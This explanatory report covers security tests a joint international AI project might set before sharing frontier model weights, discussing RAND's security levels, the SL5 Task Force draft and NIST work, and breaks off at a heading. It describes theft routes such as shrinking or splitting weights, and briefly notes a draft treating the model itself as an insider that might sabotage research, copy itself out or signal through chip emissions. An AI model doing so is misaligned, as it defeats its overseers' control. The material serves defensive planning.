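# Security standards for states seeking frontier AI model weights

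## Why would a joint AI project set a security test before sharing model weights?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and they determine what the model can do. A frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, has many billions of them. Most leading companies keep their weights private and sell use of the model through an app or a programming interface, so customers never receive the weights. Anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own machines, alter it, remove its safeguards and give it to others without the developer's involvement.

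Several writers have proposed that states build frontier AI together. The members of such a project would have to decide which of them may hold a copy of the weights. They could require each state to show first that it can keep out spies and thieves and catch disloyal staff. The case for such a test depends on what a thief gains from one copy and how the total risk changes as the number of copies grows.

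### What a thief gains

Model weights are files. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that copying them would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access. Their size helps defenders a little, because terabytes leaving a building over a network are easier to spot than a page of notes.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on the weights because they are the end product of everything expensive in AI, including computing power, training data and improvements in method. At the time, training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and, besides the weights, needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The thief might infer the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit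 into, from the weights themselves. RAND then put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These prices are old, but making a model still costs far more than running a stolen one. A big model also needs data-centre hardware, so a state gains more from a theft than an amateur does.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a snapshot of that model, but not the people who will build the next one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weights, a discrete digital object that an organisation can keep under guard in one place, from research know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. But access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so a state that receives a copy also receives a little of its partners' research.

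The theft of model weights can't be undone. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and nothing the owner does afterwards affects the copy. Shivam writes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that once a developer publishes weights, anyone who has the files can keep using and modifying them, and the developer can no longer monitor or restrict what they do. Theft has the same result without the developer's consent. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

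A joint project could cancel a careless member's passwords, fine it or expel it. None of this would retrieve the weights from whoever had copied them off that member's servers, which is why the test has to come before the transfer.

### What the project would be

A founder is a state that sets up the joint project and holds its weights from the start. An entrant is a state that joins later, or an existing member that wants more access than it has. Membership is divided into tiers, each with its own rights to the project's models. Members in the top tier have custody, which means holding a usable copy of the weights on equipment they control. Members in a lower tier might have only hosted access, which means using a model that runs on someone else's equipment.

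No project of this kind exists. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory that France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched on 2 December 2026 with the European Commission's backing. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the public consortium that will own the laboratory is to be open to more states, and the founders have not yet set the licences for its models or their parameters. The laboratory is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, so it has no model to protect yet.

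The US government has shown little sign of founding anything similar. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes an administration whose international AI work has focused mainly on exports, along with some bilateral deals. Reuters reported that G7 leaders discussed a form of graded access in June 2026, a possible scheme to let a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). Partners could have this access without holding the weights.

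Detailed designs for a joint project exist only as proposals, and two of these differ in ways that matter for security. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a partnership led by the United States, with allied democracies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth and the companies that make chips and models. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads. Its allies are grouped in three tiers, which reflect how much each pays, how much technology it receives, whether it may bid for subcontracts and how soon it gets the aircraft. In the AI version, the United States would most likely make the decisions and notify or consult its partners. The computing clusters would be on American soil, and the American national security community would run their physical, cyber and personnel security.

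Belfield sees two ways for the allies to use a model produced by the clusters. Users in every member state could reach it through a central interface, without the weights being shared. Or, given "a sufficiently secure information system", the project could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it locally. He compares the second route to a central enrichment plant that ships uranium fuel to power stations. Like the power stations, the licensed bodies would need monitoring, in their case to prevent anyone from copying the weights onwards or training dangerous abilities into the model. Belfield does not define "sufficiently secure", and a security test would be one way to define it.

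In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental body that ran early communications satellites. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people do. The project's nine founders would be the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founders' territory, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to a kill switch.

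Members vote in proportion to their shares. The United States holds 52%, the other founders hold 15% between them, 10% goes to countries in good standing, and later members buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has alone. Major decisions, including any release of weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States can therefore block any major decision. The founders together hold 67%, just over the threshold, so later members could not block a decision that all the founders supported.

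MacAskill wants "very strong" information security, and under his draft treaty a model counts as secure only if even a state-level cyberattack could not steal it. But a government can join by buying shares and agreeing to the rules. The founders may vote to keep a candidate out, but the draft sets no test for deciding when they should. He presents the proposal as work in progress, and in the notes to a second copy of the text, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

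### The arithmetic of several copies

MacAskill lists among the drawbacks of an international project that more actors could make information security harder. A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose several states hold the weights, and let p_i be the chance that somebody steals them from holder i within a year. If the thefts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

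P = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i),

that is, one minus the chance that every single holder gets through the year intact. "At least one" is the right quantity to watch because one theft is enough to put the model beyond recall, however well the other holders did.

In an invented example, four states hold the weights and each runs an independent 2% risk of a breach. The chance of at least one breach is P = 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. If one of the four is careless and its risk is 20%, P rises to 1 − (0.98³ × 0.80), or about 24.7%. The risk to the shared model has roughly tripled, even though the other three states' defences are unchanged.

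The same formula can be used to calculate how much risk one new member adds. Three founders at 2% each have a joint risk of about 5.9%. A fourth member with the same 2% risk adds 1.9 percentage points, and one with a 20% risk adds 18.8, so nearly all of the newcomer's own risk is added to the group's. If the founders would accept a joint risk of 10%, they could admit a fourth member only if its own risk were below about 4.4%. That figure would be the pass mark if a state's risk could be measured.

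Assuming independence understates the risk in some respects and overstates it in others. The holders would be running the same model, probably on similar chips and software, so one flaw in a shared component could let attackers into several of them at once. In the extreme case, any attack that gets into a well-guarded holder would also get into the worse-guarded ones, and the joint risk would equal the risk of the weakest holder.

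| Invented yearly risks of the four holders | Thefts independent | Risks fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 7.8% | 2% |
| 2%, 2%, 2%, 20% | 24.7% | 20% |

If the holders' risks are fully correlated, adding a fourth holder with a 2% risk doesn't raise the total risk, whereas it adds almost two points if the risks are independent. But replacing a 2% holder with a 20% holder raises the total risk by about 17 points in the first column and 18 in the second. Correlation therefore weakens the argument against extra copies as such, but not the argument for a security test.

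Attackers also choose their targets. A spy service that finds three holders of the weights well defended will focus on a less secure fourth, which lowers the risk for the first three and raises it for the fourth. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the known ways around a strong defence, and warns that many attempts together have a higher chance of success than the estimate for any single operation suggests. A risk estimate of 20% for a state that is rarely attacked may therefore be too low once that state receives the weights.

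The formula gives different results for the two proposals. Belfield's has one holder and one risk as long as the weights stay in American clusters. If all nine of MacAskill's founders hosted working copies, each with an independent 2% risk, the combined risk would be about 16.6%, though he would also split the encrypted weights among them, which changes the calculation. Belfield ranks an allied project below a purely national one for security and above a private one. He offers no measurement for this judgement, but the formula also gives an allied project a higher risk than a national one once other countries hold the weights.

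The formula does not supply the values of p_i. RAND asked its experts to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible 38 kinds of attack are for different attackers, and they agreed far more about weak attackers than about the strongest states. Nobody can turn these ratings into a yearly percentage for a particular state, such as the Netherlands. But a project can check which defences a state has in place and which attackers they should stop. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, work this way. Each is defined by the attackers it should defeat, from amateurs at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5.

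### What exclusion costs

A serious objection to this arithmetic is that it counts only the project's own copies of the weights. Refusing a state the weights removes that state's contribution to the risk only if it then goes without a comparable model. If it builds one and guards it badly, a poorly defended frontier model still exists, and the founders have no say over it. In the invented example, shutting out the careless entrant cuts the risk by 18.8 points. If that state has a one in four chance of ending up with an equally capable model and equally poor security, the expected reduction falls to about 14 points. If the chance were high enough, the founders would do better to let the state in and help it fix its defences.

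Belfield thinks that excluded allies would have a second-best alternative, a rival joint project without the United States. It could draw on Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He also sees reason to doubt that this would happen, because the East Asian allies depend on Washington for their defence against China. MacAskill calls the same threat an "Airbus for AGI", after the European consortium that set out to compete with Boeing and now has most of the market.

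Events in 2026 lend this some support. In July, Axios reported that the United States was blocking allies from the most powerful models (reprinted in Ya Libnan as *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere summed up the conclusion governments were drawing: "We'll build around what we can't." By December the seven European states had their laboratory. According to Telecompaper, its aims include relying less on American and Chinese providers.

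The laboratory can do useful research, but on Belfield's assumptions it will not produce a rival frontier model. Its founders put its first-phase resources at a little over €1 billion, part of it in kind. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips used to train these models. That amounts to roughly 11,400 chips running round the clock. Belfield extrapolates that a frontier training run in 2030 will need tens of millions of chips.

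The cheaper fallback is to download a model whose developer has published its weights. These open-weight models let a government run AI without depending on any single provider. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) puts them consistently a few months behind the best closed models, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for them. A state that takes this route creates no new theft risk, since the weights are already public, but the founders lose a customer and any influence they might have had over its use of AI. The appeal of the founders' offer depends mainly on how much a state suffers from being a few months behind. If the lag does little harm, the weights are a poor inducement and few states would go through an intrusive test to get them.

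Belfield replies that the United States need not exclude its allies on security grounds. It shares highly sensitive military intelligence with its partners in NATO and in AUKUS, the defence pact with Australia and Britain, and even more sensitive material within the Five Eyes. He argues that in each case the allies have reassured Washington about their security well enough to sustain the partnership. He acknowledges that the worry has some basis, and mentions Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy inside the Manhattan Project who held British citizenship.

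The reply has some merit, since it shows that states can earn this kind of trust and that the United States has found ways to check. But trust in one field has not carried over smoothly to AI. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute unless American authorities had reviewed them first, according to *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. The aim was reportedly to make sure that the models were secure before partners received them. Britain belongs to every one of the partnerships on Belfield's list. By 12 October the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. The dispute was over early access for testers,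 a much smaller matter than custody of the weights, and politics may have played as large a part as security. Still, Britain's standing as a trusted ally was not enough to prevent the request, and it had no agreed standard to cite.

States outside those partnerships have even weaker grounds for expecting access to the weights. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios in July that trusted partners should be included in the process, so that everyone applies "similar standards in controlling such technologies, rather than having something that gets imposed." A security test with known requirements would give a government like his something to work towards, provided that the founders intended to share the weights with states that passed.

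## What does each of the five security levels require?

The framework that RAND published for AI companies in 2024 is the closest thing to a ready-made test. RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight who worked in security. Six were government information security specialists, six came from the security industry, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies. The other two were experts on insider threats, which come from people with authorised access who steal, leak or sabotage. RAND used the interviews and the record of past attacks to grade attackers by their resources, then worked out which defences are needed against each grade.

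### Five grades of attacker

RAND calls its grades "operational capacity" and numbers them OC1 to OC5. Each describes the resources behind a single operation.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
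| OC4 | Leading states, in their standard operations | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The labels in the second column are only examples. The grade depends on resources, so a criminal gang that could put a hundred specialists to work for a year would count as OC4. Grades apply to operations rather than countries. The same intelligence service may run more than a hundred OC4 operations in a year and reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

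The steps between the grades are uneven. From OC4 to OC5, the staff grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold, so a site that reliably stops OC4 attacks may still be far from stopping OC5 attacks. The budgets also understate what states can do, because a state can reuse the hacking tools it has built, so its next operation costs much less than it would for someone starting from nothing.

### From attacks to defences

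RAND sorts its 38 kinds of attack into nine categories. Four concern ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing stolen credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing the main defences. A fifth is specific to AI and includes attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers. The other four are eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical intrusion (up to and including military takeover), tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 kinds against real systems.

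RAND used the experts' feasibility scores, which run from 1 to 5, to assign defences to security levels. The defence against an attack goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. For example, if an attack scored 1 for the first three grades of attacker and 3 for OC4, the defence against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks are like this, out of reach for criminals but feasible for states. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against any of them. RAND then adjusted the lists of defences with its experts, mainly so that a second defence would remain if the first failed.

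| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Access controls and logs, multifactor authentication, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | OC2 | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3 | Access to weights only through a restricted software interface, approval by several people for sensitive actions, an insider-threat programme, an elite external red team, two independent layers of security |
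| SL4 | OC4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights while in use, a ban on personal devices near the machines, integrity tests for staff, checks on investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5 | A completely isolated network, mathematical verification of key hardware, only the most reliable suppliers, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

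Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. SL3 is the first level to require demanding red-team testing, in which a group of testers attacks a system with its owner's permission.

SL1 is close to what an organisation gets by using a modern cloud provider and following ordinary security advice. SL2 requires applying industry best practice everywhere and keeping the copies of the weights on a few monitored systems. But SL2 does not account for insiders, so a disgruntled engineer could still steal the weights from a state that stopped at this level. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

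From SL3 upwards, the defender has to assume that the attacker already has some access, either as an employee or through a flaw nobody else knows about. People with permission to work on the model therefore use it through a small piece of software that makes it hard to copy, instead of handling the weights as a file. The defender also has to check its suppliers, including those that provide equipment such as air conditioners.

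SL4 requires the defender to protect the most critical points with hardware instead of trusting software. The main example is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for everyday use.

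SL5 requires the weights to be disconnected from the outside world except when the model is serving users, and RAND wanted more research on how to protect them during that time. RAND judged that SL5 was not then achievable and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection, including a model's training and its sale over the internet. On-premises deployment, RAND's term for a separate organisation running the model independently, is the closest to the situation of an entrant with custody. An entrant that only runs a finished model avoids the risks of the training stage. It still needs the security level that matches its attackers, because a thief gets the same file whether it is stolen during training or deployment.

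### A level is a claim about the result

RAND defines a level by what the defences achieve. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the attacker matched to its level. The wording for SL5 is weaker, saying that someone "could plausibly" claim that the system thwarts most top-priority operations. RAND also lists the measures it estimates are the minimum for each level, but it calls these lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects to correct them. A state could therefore adopt every measure on the SL4 list and still fall short of SL4, or reach SL4 with different measures.

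The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require. They differed over details at SL3, with some wanting to require a little more and others a little less. They disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or impractical.

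A joint project could therefore write the lists for SL1 to SL3 into a treaty with some confidence. Experts still disagree about what SL4 and SL5 require, so writing those lists into a treaty would make one side's position law. At these two levels, completing the list is also weak evidence that the weights are safe, although governments like lists because they can see when they have finished. Having skilled testers try to steal the weights would provide better evidence, and RAND includes such attempts among the SL4 measures.

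A points system would also be a poor way to assess a state's security. Strength in one category of defence does not make up for weakness in another, because each category of attack can be a separate path to the weights. A state with full marks in eight of the nine categories and zero in the ninth would average 89%, but a thief could still steal the weights through the ninth. A project that followed RAND's reasoning would require a pass in every category.

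The levels also cover little of the risk from the entrant's own government. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret, though it warns that an organisation will find its weights much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets on their own soil. In a joint project, the government would hold the weights and could order its staff to make another copy. A site's security level measures how well it resists thieves and disloyal employees, so even SL5 would not show whether the site's owner will keep a promise.

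### A draft standard for the top level

RAND's SL5 list is a page of short labels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote for the SL5 Task Force, gives a far more detailed version. It appeared in March as version 0.1. The task force is a non-profit founded in 2025 that brings together engineers from frontier AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. Contributors to the standard include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though contributing did not commit them to everything in the text. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the aim is cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain security that can withstand the most capable states. An online copy of the standard, updated on 4 June, contains 43 controls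 and is still labelled the first revision.

The draft is deliberately incomplete. It covers what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and trained staff, because a company can't add these quickly once it discovers it needs them. It is written as additions to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A site would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

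The attacker is RAND's OC5, with skills years ahead of public knowledge and the infrastructure of a state. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research. They argue that the model's main value would then be the research it does inside the company, which makes it easier to give up selling access over the internet. They want to protect more than the weights, including research software and the model's inputs and outputs. They also treat the model itself as a possible insider threat, since it might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, but they leave defences specific to that threat for later versions.

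The outermost technical barrier is the SL5 network, which has no connection to any outside network. It may link several buildings, including offices in other cities, if they all meet the standard. Traffic between buildings passes through two successive encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data. Material from outside, including training data, waits in a separate staging area for automatic screening, and people review what the screening flags. Nobody yet knows how to reliably detect hostile data from a sophisticated attacker.

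The weight enclaves are inside this network. They are isolated parts of a data centre where the weights are used and only approved code runs. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its inner workings all happen there. All code must pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it enters, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside. Researchers do their faster, messier work elsewhere on the SL5 network. Experiments written by the model also run outside the enclaves, in a confined environment with few privileges.

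Each enclave must fit in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Any transfer too large for the outgoing data limit has to travel on encrypted drives. These rules would suit a joint project that trains a model in one place and delivers a finished copy to each custodian, because deliveries are occasional. They fit badly with MacAskill's plan to split the computing power between the United States and the other founders if the project meant to train a single model across several sites, because the machines in such a run normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues call the effect on distributed training a key open question. Their only workaround, which they call speculative, is to carry updates between sites once a day.

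### How fast the weights could leave

Limiting outgoing data is the simplest idea in the draft and perhaps the most useful. Model weights are enormous, and most of a model's answers are small. If the hardware at the edge of an enclave can physically send data out only slowly, a thief who controls every computer inside still needs a long time to copy the weights out, even if nobody notices the theft.

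For a file of S bytes and a limit of R bits per second, the time needed is

T = 8S / R,

because a byte has eight bits. Two terabytes is 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, that takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

| Outgoing limit | Time for 2 terabytes to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
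| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 5.1 years |

Thiergart and colleagues call for a limit that makes theft infeasible on an acceptable time scale. They don't set a figure because the threshold depends on the model's size and on the attacker. An OC5 operation may last for years, so 185 days may not be enough, although it gives defenders six months to notice if they are monitoring for theft.

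A thief could also shrink the file by rounding its numbers. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 cuts the size by three quarters and the transfer time from 185 days to 46. The rounded copy might perform somewhat worse, but it may still be good enough for the thief.

In a joint project, several members would hold the same weights, but the limit applies to each enclave separately. Someone who had broken into four enclaves could take a different quarter of the file from each, which would again divide the time by four. Combined with rounding, this would cut the 185 days to less than 12. Breaking into four sites is much harder than breaking into one, but a project that let each member choose its own limit would overlook the risk. It would do better to set one limit for the whole model and divide it among the holders.

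The same limit applies to legitimate users. If a token takes up about four bytes, one megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens, or more than 23,000 words, per second. That is a lot for human readers, but it would support only about 600 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each, and an automated research laboratory might want many more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out less data, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or passing on only summaries. Systems that need a lot of data could move inside the enclave. This approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, and Thiergart and colleagues say that a site where this isn't true would need other controls.

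RAND's experts had argued heatedly about such limits two years earlier. Some thought them extremely useful with almost no side effects, while others thought them ineffective and damaging to legitimate use. Judging by the arithmetic, both camps could be right about different sites. A limit of one megabit per second would barely affect a government department that asks a model for written analysis, but it would be unworkable for a company serving millions of customers.

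### Buildings and chips

Limits on cables can't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the draft also sets rules for buildings. These borrow from ICD 705, the American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The draft divides a site into red zones, where protected information may be present, and black zones, which have no network path to that information. The walls, floor and ceiling of a red zone must form a closed shell, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material lies in the open, or within fifteen if it is locked away.

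Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals, and a well-equipped spy can sometimes work out from these what a machine is processing. To guard against this, the draft requires shielding around the red zone and again around each rack of chips that handles the protected model. The rack shielding should weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The draft also raises the possibility that an advanced model could vary its own chips' emissions to send messages out. It leaves open whether every rack needs shielding this strong, and whether an enclave should be a rack, a room or a whole building.

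Chips are the part a state is least able to arrange for itself. The draft calls for each AI chip to protect the weights even when attackers control the host, the computer it is plugged into. In outline, the chip receives encrypted data and blocks the host from the relevant memory before decrypting the data and computing. It encrypts the results before letting the host back in. Links between chips are also encrypted, and the chip should detect attempts to open it up and might respond by erasing its secrets.

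The chip also has to prove that it is doing all this. It produces an attestation, a signed statement of what the chip is and which software it runs, which others can check remotely. The signing key goes into the chip during manufacture, and the host can't read it. Before sending weights to an entrant's data centre, a founder could in principle ask for this statement and withhold the weights if the chip or its software was not on the approved list.

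Current chips fall short. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the host's processor, and makers of commercial chips generally don't promise protection against physical attack. The way chips check code also leaves a gap, because an attacker might combine individually approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. One proposed remedy is to have the chip verify the whole sequence, which requires the chip makers' cooperation. Another is to permit only larger blocks of code that someone has already checked as a unit, which makes more work for the site.

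New security features have to be in a chip's design before production starts, and developing them takes years. An entrant can build a shielded hall with its own money and contractors, but if chips with the required features don't exist, neither the entrant nor the founders can pass this section of the test.

### Two people and five grades of staff

Thiergart and colleagues rely heavily on rules against leaving one person alone with anything important. At least two authorised people must be present in a red zone at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights, or on the keys that protect them, need approval from two people, one of whom must hold the highest grade of staff clearance. The system can enforce this by splitting a key between them so that neither half works alone. Two people can still conspire, so NIST's catalogue suggests rotating the pairs to make that harder.

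Vetting is the investigation of a person before and during their access to secrets. The draft assigns every post in the organisation one of five vetting grades, SenL-1 to SenL-5. These grades don't correspond to RAND's five security levels, and a site at SL5 employs people at all five grades. SenL-1 covers ordinary company access. SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights, the only people who may enter a red zone without an escort.

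All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two grades, investigators also interview candidates and their referees. Staff at SenL-1 and SenL-2 sign a confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring through periodic criminal-record checks and account audits. From SenL-3, staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and from SenL-4 they must give notice of travel. Custodians at SenL-5 work under intensive monitoring and face restrictions after they leave. Staff are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest grade and every 13 months at the highest.

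Thiergart and colleagues show the least confidence in the part of their draft on vetting and monitoring staff. A company can ask people about their past and check public records, but it can't search a government's intelligence files. The researchers doubt that private vetting is enough against an OC5 attacker and leave open whether governments will have to take part. They also name California and Illinois as places where local law may make the monitoring they want hard to carry out.

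A state starts from a better position than a company here, since it may already have a vetting service and a counter-intelligence agency. The draft would then set a minimum standard for the state's own clearance system. If that system required less of weight custodians than SenL-5 requires of a company's staff, the state would have trouble arguing that it met SL5.

### What the existing standards leave out

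The US government's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST has started work on one. In July it published a first draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which was open for public comment until 25 September. The draft is a study of threats that should inform later guidelines, so nobody can yet certify a data centre against it.

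Guo and Tomlinson start from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers and ask what is different about AI. They divide a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. The access zone differs most from its counterpart in a supercomputer because it passes requests from outside users to the model. It also fetches outside data, and both functions expose it to attack. In the computing zone, customers may share hardware, and one of them might break into another's portion. The largest centres are harder to monitor because some piece of hardware fails every day, sometimes every hour, and these constant faults can obscure signs of an intruder.

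Of the two American drafts, NIST's describes a data centre whose business depends on its connection to the outside world, while the SL5 draft describes a network with no public connection. The drafts overlap in one respect, since Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security centres could limit the rate at which data enters and leaves.

NIST's draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, building, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to related work. That is a large omission for an entrant's test, because perimeters, supplier checks and vetting are meant to stop attacks outside ordinary computer security, which RAND's experts disagreed about most. NIST's guidelines also don't apply to American national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve, and a joint project's data centre might well be such a system.

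Older standards fill some of the gaps. RAND's SL3 list includes another set of NIST controls, SP 800-171, or an equivalent. Its SL4 list includes FedRAMP High, the strictest American baseline for cloud services used by federal agencies. But none of these was written for model weights, and Thiergart and colleagues think even the intelligence rules for secure rooms may need updating for AI data centres. RAND also observes that the requirements on American critical infrastructure do not reliably keep foreign states out. Many general frameworks let each organisation set its own security goals, so two sites can comply with the same framework and have very different defences.

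All three documents were written in the United States, mainly for organisations there, and RAND explicitly excludes what governments could do beyond the companies' own measures. Founders who used them to test states would have to decide which foreign rules are equivalent to the American ones. Thiergart and colleagues list a smaller version of this problem among their unsettled questions, which is how to screen people who are not American citizens, and staff at offices abroad, to an equivalent standard.

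## Which level should each tier of access demand?

An entrant could use a frontier model in five ways, each giving it more control than the last. It could query a hosted model that the founders run for all members. It could have a dedicated copy that runs on the founders' machines but serves only the entrant. The founders could place a sealed copy on the entrant's soil, in equipment that runs the model without letting local staff read the weights. The entrant could have full custody of the weights, or full custody with the right to train the model further.

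It would be a mistake to match the five tiers of access in order to RAND's five security levels, from SL1 for queries to SL5 for further training. RAND's levels measure how well a site protects weights, and the top three tiers all put the same weights in the entrant's building.

### Identical weights need identical protection

Suppose the founders guard a model at SL5 and give custody to an entrant whose data centre meets SL3. A leading spy service mounts one of its standard operations, which RAND grades OC4. It has little chance against the founders, but the entrant's site was only ever meant to stop criminals and insiders. If the service steals the weights there, everything the founders spent on going beyond SL3 is wasted. As a first approximation, weights W held at n sites are only as safe as the worst site:

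L(W) = min(SL₁, SL₂, …, SLₙ).

The formula leaves out the number of copies, and four sites at SL4 carry more risk than one. But it still rules out letting some members hold the same model's weights at a lower security level. The founders can still treat members differently by offering them different forms of access or different models.

"The same weights" has to include close copies. Otherwise, a member might round the weights to shrink the file, or adjust the model slightly, and claim the result is a new model that needs a lower security level. An encrypted copy can be treated differently if the key is stored elsewhere, because a thief who took only the copy couldn't run it.

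The founders have to follow the rule too. They might want to hold a newcomer to a higher standard than their own, which would reduce the risk a little. In the earlier invented example, four holders with a 2% yearly risk each had a joint risk of 7.8%. Cutting the newcomer's risk to 0.1% lowers the joint risk to 6.0%, while leaving the newcomer at 2% and halving the risk of each of the three founders lowers it to 4.9%. An entrant told to reach SL5 by founders at SL3 could fairly object that the founders should improve their own security first.

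### What changes from rung to rung

An entrant that only sends queries holds no weights, so strictly speaking no RAND level applies to it. But a thief with an official's login could misuse the model until someone noticed, or collect enough answers to train an imitation. The founders can close a stolen account, so the basic measures on RAND's SL1 and SL2 lists would probably be enough for the entrant's own computers.

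With a dedicated hosted copy, the weights stay at a founder's site, which needs the full level for that model. The entrant may want this copy to have fewer restrictions than the shared service, for example so that its cyber defenders can study attacks. A stolen login would then be worth more, so the founders would have reason to vet users and monitor what they do, even though the entrant holds no weights.

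A sealed copy puts the weights in the entrant's territory, so the building needs the full level. The seal must also keep out the entrant's own government. Vendors generally don't promise that today's commercial chips will resist physical attack, so for now the founders should set the level for a sealed copy as if the entrant had full custody.

The right to train further doesn't change the level for the original weights, but it makes that level harder to meet, because researchers need to change code and run experiments, which puts more people and software near the weights. Training also produces new weights that may be more dangerous than the originals, so the founders would have to test the new model and set a level for it separately.

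Security requirements therefore rise sharply only at the tier where the weights leave the founders' equipment. Entrants at lower tiers have to protect accounts and data, while those at that tier or above have to meet whatever security level the model requires.

### How dangerous is the model?

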